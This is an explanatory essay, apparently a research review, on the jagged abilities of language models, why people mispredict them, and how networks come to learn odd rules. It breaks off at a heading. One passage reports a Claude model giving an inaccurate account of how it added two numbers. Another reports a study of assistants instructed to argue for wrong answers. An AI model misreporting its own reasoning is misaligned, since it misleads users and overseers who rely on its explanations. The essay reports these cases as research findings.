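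The researchers call this a lower bound. If the model rejects a good answer, it misunderstood the concept when grading, and if it rejects a bad one, it misunderstood the concept when answering. The procedure misses cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. However, this is a lower bound only if every mismatch comes from a misunderstanding. A model might understand what second cousins are and still make a mistake when tracing a complicated family tree. It might also fail to insert a real error when asked to, and the grader would then be right to accept the answer.

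### Would people do any better?

The study had no human control group. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who can define a concept misuse it. The rate is surely above zero, since physics students can recite Newton's third law and misapply it.

This is a problem for the study on its own terms. If some people can define a concept but not use it, their interpretations belong to F_h, and the definition is not a keystone. A model that did the same would be failing in a way that people do, and asking for a definition would be a poor test of understanding for both people and models.

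Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by making the keystones harder. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it passed the keystones and then answered ten more classification questions correctly. Models met this standard 19 per cent of the time when the keystone was only a definition, and 40 per cent of the time when it also included four correct classifications. The researchers call this a modest gain, but the standard is demanding. Someone who got each question right 85 per cent of the time would meet it only about 20 per cent of the time, assuming the mistakes were independent.

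Some of the test material is also debatable. The posts used for psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the question is whether he shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. Three psychologists judged each post and the majority decided the right answer, so a psychologist in the minority would have been marked wrong, as would a model that gave the same answer. In the generation task, the extra conditions for literary techniques included random ones, such as using no adjectives. A model could understand analogies and still fail to meet that condition.

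None of this explains away "out" and "soft". The examples show that some combinations of right and wrong answers would be very surprising in a person, but they don't show how common such combinations are. To find out, we would need people who can define the concepts to attempt the same tasks. If they got 5 per cent wrong, the models' failures would look strange, but if they got 25 per cent wrong, most of the classification result would need no special explanation.

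### The same gap in later studies

All seven models are old by late-2026 standards, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark on current models. The closest recent evidence comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to use this to predict their behaviour.

*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes one such test, SimpleToM. In one of its stories, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she has paid, whether paying was reasonable. A person who realises that Mary doesn't know about the mould, because she can't see inside the can, will find the other two questions easy.

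In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) reported results for three small models with public weights. The gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024. It recognised what the characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about behaviour and reasonableness correctly. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A score that far below chance suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps expecting characters to act on everything the reader has been told. An observer could learn to predict that mistake, but not from the 99.4 per cent score alone.

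The gap also depended heavily on the test. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models. On OpenToM, which uses longer chains of inference, it was at most 8.5 points. On a test of how beliefs change over time, one model did slightly better on the harder questions than on those about recognising mental states.

Larger models have had similar trouble. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on real conversations, including counselling sessions. Given a conversation, most models could pick out what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80 per cent of the time. But when given only a description of the speaker's state of mind and asked which of four continuations came next, most scored around 25 per cent or lower, no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83 per cent, so not all language models have this limit.

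Some of the failures on the forecasting task may reflect how little information the models had, though. The models did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation. The ordinary checkers also disagreed so often that the researchers discarded almost half of the items, although a professional counsellor and one of the paper's authors did nearly perfectly on a sample of 20 questions.

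*Bias Cascade* (November 2026) found something similar when models acted out people in social simulations. According to the paper, the models failed to reproduce known patterns of human behaviour mainly because they did not act on their social knowledge. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 its own correct or incorrect judgement about what people would do, its score for reproducing these patterns rose only from 0.453 to 0.520.

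*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates such results to the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It describes models as having a near-human command of the form of language and a real but uneven ability to use its meaning. Models that reason before answering do much better on some of these tests, though their accuracy still depends on how common the correct output is in ordinary text.

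### Missing abilities and failed tests

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Most adults are competent at multiplication, but few could multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, because they can't hold enough digits in memory.

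Firestone wanted researchers to make comparisons fairer by giving people and machines similar constraints, or by adapting the task to each. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou had shown in 2019 how much this can matter. Image classifiers sometimes give confident labels, such as "starfish", to patterns that look meaningless to people. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option for coloured noise. When people also had to choose from a short list, they picked the classifier's label more often than chance.

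Language models have also been given unfair tests. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. With 15 discs, the shortest solution takes 32,767 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Critics replied that several models could write a short program that solved the puzzle. They also found that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have counted as correct.

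*beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a common pattern in arguments that discount language models' abilities. A critic admits that the models do impressive things, shows that they fail in a simple artificial setting, and concludes that the impressive results are not what they seem. This conclusion follows only if nothing about the setting itself caused the failure.

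The simplest check is to change the test and see whether the failure goes away. In the Llama experiment, Saxena and colleagues reminded the model of the character's state of mind before asking what the character would do. Its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Adding a little training on related questions with their answers brought it to 69.7 per cent. This help therefore removed much of the original failure.

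But help can supply a missing ability as well as reveal a hidden one. The question tested whether the model could connect Mary's ignorance to her behaviour, and a reminder partly makes that connection for it. Saxena and colleagues therefore don't claim that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. On another test, they compared brief training on answered questions with equally brief training on the stories alone. The answered questions improved two of the models' scores by 13 to 16 points more than the stories alone, which didn't help at all. The extra information in the answers seems to have mattered, so the training did more than reveal an existing skill. Help can also have mixed effects. Worked examples in the prompt improved Llama's predictions of behaviour but lowered its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26 to 14 per cent.

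The required format can also cause failures. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) describes cases in which researchers stopped a reasoning model after a tenth of its working and made it answer at once. The model gave partial results or got the sign wrong, but it reached the right answer when allowed to continue freely from the same point. The forced answers therefore underestimated what it could do, although it may not have had the right answer when it was stopped, since continuing also gave it more time to calculate.

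Researchers can also look inside the network. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury without a chair, because its output combines the contributions of many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A sound mechanism may fail to switch on, receive a wrong representation of the input, be outweighed by worse mechanisms, or run out of computing steps. In one experiment they cite, language models failed almost every time at matching brackets. When researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms already inside the models, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This is much better evidence of a hidden ability than success after a hint in the prompt, because the intervention added no information about the answers.

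Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the image of an empty facade. GPT-4o had some command of rhyme, since it could explain the scheme and spot its own mistake, but that command did not control what it wrote. In people, the abilities to explain a task, do it and find errors in it usually go together, because the same principles guide all three. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support them. For example, when a version of Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one, which gives the right answer but wasn't how it had done the sum.

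What an observer can conclude from a failed test depends on what they want to predict. Someone who plans to rely on a model next week should care about its performance under ordinary conditions, because a hidden ability that never reaches the output is of little use to them. Someone who worries about misuse should care about competence, because another user may find the prompt that draws the ability out. A failed test is fairly good evidence of how the model will ordinarily perform, but weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

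### What is a benchmark measuring?

Psychologists would call the trouble with human exams a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a physics exam in difficult English partly measures reading. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that we can check a test by seeing whether its scores relate to other things as we would expect if it measured the ability. Two tests of the same ability should agree, and a good score should predict success at tasks that require that ability.

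The two self-grading measures in the potemkin study do badly on this check. Both are meant to detect faulty concepts, but their correlation across the nine models is about −0.5. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself often on the first measure and had the lowest failure rate on the second, while Gemini 2.0 showed the reverse pattern. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two measures probably don't capture the same weakness.

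Many benchmarks have more basic problems. In a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. A benchmark can rank models without clearly defining reasoning, but then nobody can say what a high score should let us predict.

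Decades of evidence support exams written for people, but that evidence comes from human candidates and may not apply to machines. The bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether a candidate can interview a frightened client or notice that a document is missing, partly because lawyers learn these skills elsewhere and partly because a person who can pass the exam can usually learn them. A machine's percentile also depends on who else took the exam. Eric Martínez pointed out in 2024 that the comparison behind GPT-4's top-10-per-cent result on the bar exam included many people who were retaking it after failing. He estimated that GPT-4 would have been below the 69th percentile among candidates at a July sitting.

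In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) suggest a standard that doesn't rely on resemblance to people. They treat an ability as a disposition to succeed that shows up in several ways, and they want evaluations to predict how a system will do on actual tasks. By this standard, defining, writing, judging and correcting haikus are each one piece of evidence about the same ability. Testers would have to measure how strongly these correlate in models, as psychologists did in people.

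A short test would also need wrong answers that match common mistakes, like those in the Force Concept Inventory. Writing them for language models would require a catalogue of the mistakes that models make, and each new model might need its own catalogue.

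## What do people expect of an AI after seeing it succeed or fail?

Most people who use a language model never test it systematically. They ask it a few questions and use the answers to decide what else to use it for. For example, a shop owner who gets a good meeting summary from a model may then let it answer customers' emails, even though it may be bad at that.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people revise their belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. They call this the human generalisation function and write it as b(x | x′, f), where b is the belief, f is the model, x is the question it has yet to answer and x′ is the question whose answer the person has seen.

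### When people choose the questions

A benchmark fixes its questions in advance. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be the share of the test that question x makes up. The model's score is then

Σₓ p(x) t(x, f(x)).

When people choose the questions, the shares depend on what they believe about the model. If h(x|f) is the share of model f's use that goes to question x, its performance in use is

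Σₓ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

A model can raise this second sum by answering more questions correctly, but it can also lower the sum by making people confident enough to ask questions the model can't answer.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. People recognise the first model's limits and use it only for arithmetic, but they assume the second can do all three topics. The table shows the results if the topics are equally common.

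| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Score on all three topics | Score where people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | right | wrong | wrong | 33% | 100% |
| Model 2 | right | wrong | right | 67% | 67% |

Model 2 can correctly answer everything that Model 1 can and more, but it makes more mistakes in use. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −k. Model 1 is then worth 1 to its users and Model 2 is worth 2 − k, so Model 2 is better if k is less than 1, which means that a mistake does less harm than a correct answer does good.

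The same reversal is possible for almost any two models where one can answer everything the other can. The stronger model has to get at least one question wrong, and the weaker one has to get at least one right. The reversal would then happen if people asked the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer. Real people don't choose questions so perversely, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it as common for people to use an AI more when they judge it more accurate. To know how often people go wrong, we need to know what those judgements are.

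### What changes people's minds

In an online survey by Vafa and colleagues, each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements.

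When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change anyone's beliefs about the model. People who see a model answer a question about a television comedy, for example, don't conclude anything about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, and used mostly those in later rounds.

People's reactions were fairly predictable from the text of the two questions. The best predictor was BERT, a small Google language model from 2018 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the survey, with an AUC of 0.81. This means that, given a random pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and a random pair that didn't, it rated the first as more likely to cause a change 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor that knew only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. However, the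 researchers chose the test pairs from those that an earlier version of the fine-tuned model had rated most or least likely to change beliefs, so ordinary pairs would probably be harder to predict.

People were more likely to change their minds after an AI's mistake than after a success. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46 per cent chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Difficulty seemed to matter too. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change anyone's view of whether the AI could do advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained a change by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

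These are sensible ways to judge a person. In a smaller survey on chemistry and logic questions, the researchers showed people answers from humans and language models without saying which were which. When people were confident that the next answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if the answer came from a human.

### Are stronger models harder to judge?

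Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their successes and failures matched people's expectations. If the model answers correctly, the score for that question is b, the belief that it would. If it answers wrongly, the score is α(1 − b), where α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. Someone who weighs the two errors this way should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for four of the models.

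| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at the 99 per cent threshold. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, did best at 99 per cent. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

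The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions that a model got wrong, and it is roughly the average of 1 − b on those questions. So on the questions each model failed, people gave GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of being right and Alpaca about 61 per cent. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs, so a difference that small might be due to chance. The score also counts every sampled pair, including those where a person who required 99 per cent confidence would not have used the model.

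BERT also estimated the beliefs used in this calculation, based on a survey about unnamed models. Someone who knew they were dealing with GPT-4 might have expected something different. All eight models date from 2023 or early 2024, so we can learn little about current models from the ranking. There is better support for the finding that all the models failed where people didn't expect them to. For example, Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it would get a sum of small whole numbers right, but it got the sum wrong.

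### Judging a machine by what people find hard

A simple explanation for these surprises is that people assume the same tasks are hard for a machine as for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their account, people place an AI on a single scale of ability and tasks on a single scale of difficulty, but they judge difficulty by how hard the tasks are for humans.

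They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for adults recruited online. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, so how hard people found a problem didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, though this may not hold for other sets of problems.

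In one study, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged about 90 per cent on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. Another 222 people made estimates for a randomly chosen person. As difficulty rose, these estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. Participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics overall than a person, but still expected it to struggle where people do.

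They also learned from its answers as they would from a person's. When it solved a problem that 87 per cent of people fail, they raised their estimate for another problem by about 13 points more than when it solved one that only 7 per cent fail. When it failed an easy problem, they lowered their estimate by about 5 points more than when it failed a hard one. But for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy problem did not predict worse performance on other problems than any other failure did.

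This can make people trust an AI too little as well as too much. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more like mistakes a person would make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more human mistake than a comparison of baby foods. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so its strange mistakes put some parents off a good product.

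### Expecting an AI to choose as we would

The same habit affects predictions of behaviour, where there may be no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine economic choices with small amounts of real money at stake. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when deciding for a user. They saw the exact instructions it had received and earned a bonus for each close prediction. The table shows the averages for four of the choices.

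| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

On every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale used by He and colleagues, where 0 means that people predicted the human average and 1 means that they predicted GPT-4o's actual choice, the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these low figures slightly overstate how well people predicted GPT-4o, because the scale ignores direction. In the betting problem, people thought GPT-4o would bet more than they themselves did, but it bet far less.

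People also expected GPT-4o to be like them individually. Those who gave away more tokens predicted it would give away more, even in a sharing problem they hadn't faced. A second group of 300 people projected their own choices onto other people to about the same extent, but their average predictions were much more accurate because other people really are similar to them.

These mistakes can make a better AI do more harm. Suppose a user has to pick a number, and loses the square of however far off they are. They can guess blindly, which loses 1 on average, work out the right number, which takes an effort that varies from day to day, or let an AI choose. They believe the AI's errors are half their actual size. If the AI is always off by 2.2, the user thinks it is off by 1.1 and expects to lose 1.21, so they don't use it. If a new version is off by 1.8, they think it is off by 0.9 and expect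 to lose only 0.81. They now use it whenever the effort of working out the number would be equivalent to losing more than 0.81. Each time they do, they lose 3.24, so they are worse off than when they ignored the AI, even though it has improved. He and colleagues prove this theoretical result in general for users who underestimate an AI's errors, but the experiment didn't test whether people would hand over their decisions.

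### Consultants at the edge of GPT-4's abilities

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on professionals, run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster, and got quality ratings about 30 per cent higher.

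The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but reading it correctly required details from the interview notes they were also given. GPT-4 tended to get the wrong answer from the same material. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the training materials. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

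Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe GPT-4's abilities as a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem about equally hard to a consultant can fall on either side of it. They attribute the consultants' wrong answers to relying too much on the AI. That is plausible, but the main results don't include what the consultants believed about GPT-4 beforehand. The experiment also had only one task outside the frontier, designed so that GPT-4 would struggle, though current models may well solve it. The experiment therefore shows that good professionals can fail to notice such a task, but not how many of their tasks are like that.

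### Does experience correct these expectations?

A study by He and colleagues found no sign that people learn an AI's weaknesses by using it. Participants who used AI more were no better than the others at predicting GPT-4o's choices. This may be because ordinary use teaches people little about how an AI would bet or share money. In an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people received direct evidence of an AI's uneven abilities and still expected those abilities to be highly correlated.

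*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Participants answered science, logic and probability questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent of the time. The researchers considered the two equally persuasive in that case.

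The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier trial got only 47 per cent right with two options to choose from. People who can't answer a question themselves have little chance of noticing that an assistant is always wrong about it. This will be less of a problem in programming, where bad code often fails to run, than in medical or legal advice, where a mistake may take years to show. On the other hand, these assistants were equally reliable on every question, so participants had to learn only whether to trust the assistant, while users of a real model also have to learn which of its answers to trust.

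Dreyfuss and Raux tested that harder kind of learning. Participants assigned each of 60 clearly labelled mathematics problems to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were grade-school level and half were high-school level. People solved 78 per cent of the grade-school problems but only 23 per cent of the high-school ones. The AI solved 66 per cent of each kind, so the best policy was to use it only for the high-school problems. After all 60 rounds, 55 per cent of those who had worked with a human-like AI called Morgan chose this policy, but 34 per cent chose Morgan for everything.

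The mistake made little difference in this case. On the final 20 problems, using Morgan for everything would give about 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with about 14.4 for the best policy. People might have learned faster if the difference had been larger.

### Should we change the model, the interface or the user?

Developers could try to make models' failures match people's expectations. They could teach Model 2 single-variable calculus, but they would first have to discover the gap, and a general-purpose model covers far too many topics to check one by one. Making Model 2 forget multivariable calculus would also match expectations, but it would make the model less useful. A developer who cared only about matching expectations would have no reason to prefer teaching the model to making it forget.

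A model could also warn its users when it is likely to fail, if it could predict its own failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model gained a dollar for each contract it accepted and completed, and lost a dollar for each one it accepted and failed. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, but the models varied a lot in how well they learned from these results. Users would therefore still have to find out how far to trust each model's warnings.

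No single model could eliminate the mistakes people make when they expect an AI to share their preferences. If a generous user and a stingy one both expect it to choose as they would, at least one of them will be wrong. Personalised models would help, but they would need a lot of information about their users.

Changing the interface is easier. Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI to a second group as a "black box", with no name and no human-like features. The share of people who used it for everything fell from 34 to 15 per cent, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55 to 73 per cent, but the two groups together had only 117 people. In an earlier and larger sample, without the grade-school and high-school labels, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best policy. It also made people think less of the AI and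 assign it fewer problems. Companies that sell friendly assistants may not want that, and it would be a loss wherever people already use an AI too little.

The consultants who got training did worst on the brand task, though the gap between them and the consultants who had only GPT-4 could be due to chance (p was about 0.08). The training covered how to get good results from GPT-4, which may have made them more willing to rely on it. A course on where a model fails might do better, but someone would have to find those failures and update the course for each new model.

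Users can always try a model on a fair sample of the work they want from it and check the answers, which gives them the same guarantee as a held-out test. But checking takes the most effort for the work that people most want help with. If the model gets 20 answers in a row right, a user can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, they would need to check about 300 answers and find no mistakes.

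## Why do machines learn different rules from the same examples?

A user who checks 300 of a model's answers learns how well it does on similar work. To predict how it will do on other work, they need some idea of the rule behind the answers, and many rules fit the same examples. Which rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias. That bias has several sources, including the design of the network and the kinds of problem its developers can mark automatically, and some of these make a model more likely to learn rules that few people would think of.

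### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, used an ordinary program to solve them, and wrote each solution as a sentence of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved. The model learned to predict the next symbol, just as a chatbot's network learns to predict the next piece of a word.

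It failed on only two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the original program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training set covered about 0.00001 per cent of them.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

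This is because random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards probably included none. Every training solution passed through an almost finished board, but that board was the result of a long list of moves. Almost certainly, no training example started with an almost finished board written out.

A person who had learned to solve hard boards would know what the moves were for, so they could also finish an easy one. The model's rule produced the same moves on scrambled boards, but it didn't include that goal in a form that worked on other boards. A general-purpose model has much more varied training and would probably not fail this way. The example is still useful because we know everything the model was trained on, which is never true of a commercial chatbot.

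### Why networks prefer simple rules

Bhatia's training data left out easy boards, so something else had to determine what the model did with them. Part of the answer is the network itself. A large network has enough weights to fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would be useless on new cases. Even so, such networks usually generalise well, although classical theory predicted that they would generalise badly.

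Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the reason in how weights correspond to rules. Many different settings of the weights make a network follow the same rule. If we choose the weights at random, we are more likely to get a rule that many settings produce. They argued that these are the simple rules, using a result from information theory:

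P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the rule f, K(f) is approximately the length of the rule's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The upper limit on P(f) drops steeply as the rule gets more complex. If a is 1, a rule that takes ten more bits to describe has a limit about a thousand times lower.

This implies that if some rules are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple, but it doesn't prove that networks are biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tested a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights. If every rule had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Some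 came up again and again, and all the frequent ones were simple. According to the curve fitted to the results, the most common rule has a probability of about 1 in 90, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

In real networks, an optimiser adjusts the weights during training instead of picking them at random, and it might add a bias of its own. The researchers compared how often two optimisers found each rule with an estimate of how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fitted the training examples. The frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. The researchers concluded that the optimiser was probably not the main reason networks generalise, but they said the question needed much more work. The test used one small network, and the plainest version of the standard optimiser never fitted the examples.

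A network's preference for simplicity also depends on its design. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), each design favours a particular level of complexity, which can be high or low. It is low with popular components such as ReLUs, units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. A low level suits many real problems, but not all. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the same small network that did well on simple rules did badly on complicated ones.

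*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that the classical proof connecting simplicity to good generalisation concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of the individual model that training produces, and nobody has an equivalent proof for that.

### Simple for a network, odd for a person

Machines that favour simple rules can still be hard to predict, because the rules that are simple for them are often not the ones that are simple for us. For example, a person can state the rule "say yes if an odd number of the inputs are yes" in a few words, but it is generally hard for neural networks to learn because changing any single input reverses the answer.

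Addition shows how different the order of difficulty can be for children and for neural networks. Children learn to start with the units column, because each column may pass a carry to the one on its left. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small networks on a million sums, each adding four numbers between 0 and 999. The networks learned to get the thousands digit right first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. The researchers then made the networks write their answers backwards, starting with the units as children do. The networks still learned the highest digit first, and they took longer overall.

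The explanation is statistical. If one of the four numbers is in the nine hundreds, the total tends to be larger, so that number's first digit gives some information about the first digit of the answer. But if we know only that one number ends in 7, we can't predict the answer's last digit any better than chance, because the other three numbers are random. The networks seem to learn the easiest correlation first, which then helps them find others. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the answer's thousands digit with a random one, the networks' predictions for most of the lower digits stayed close to guesswork even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

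Learning in this way can produce mistakes that a child wouldn't make. Some networks learned to sort four numbers, and their typical error was to mix up the digits of two similar numbers. Given 9312 and 9347, such a network might write 9317 and 9342. A child might put the numbers in the wrong order but probably wouldn't invent new ones. Zhao and colleagues report that similar problems persist in larger, pretrained models and in models that write out their working.

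Long multiplication is hard for a different reason. As UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains, the learner has to store partial products and use them much later. Standard fine-tuning is good at teaching a model patterns in the answers but bad at teaching it to track these products. Children avoid much of this difficulty because a teacher shows them where to write each partial product.

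### What can you learn from one number?

In Tenenbaum's number game, players see a few numbers and judge which others fit the same rule. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the game to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They used 255 sets of examples that people had already been given, and for each set they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100, ten times.

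After a single example, o1-mini barely generalised. When shown only 15, it accepted little besides 15 itself, while people also tended to accept nearby numbers and multiples of five. With more examples, o1-mini's answers became more like people's, and after four they fitted the Bayesian model of the game about as well as people's did.

The size principle suggests an explanation. If the rule is "multiples of five", a number picked at random from those that fit the rule will be 15 with probability 1/20. If the rule is "only 15", the probability is 1. So a learner that judges rules solely by how well they explain the example will always choose "only 15". People have priors against such an odd rule, so they keep other possibilities in mind.

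Bazigaran and Sohn tested this by removing the priors from the Bayesian model and measuring its mismatch with the actual answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the priors raised the mismatch from 0.30 to 0.66 for people but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.42 for o1-mini. So o1-mini behaved more like a learner without priors, although the model without priors still didn't describe it very well. o1-mini also relied slightly more on mathematical rules than people did. When the examples were close together, people accepted other numbers nearby, but o1-mini showed little tendency to do so.

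The instructions were minimal and encouraged plain yes-or-no answers, so o1-mini may have taken "yes" to mean "I'm fairly sure". Other models the researchers tried, including GPT-4o, were even less systematic. All of these models are now old, but newer ones also differ from people in many psychology experiments. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 such experiments. In the text-only experiments, the best model's answers matched people's average answers with an R² of 0.59, whereas two groups of people would match each other at about 0.93.

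### Shortcuts

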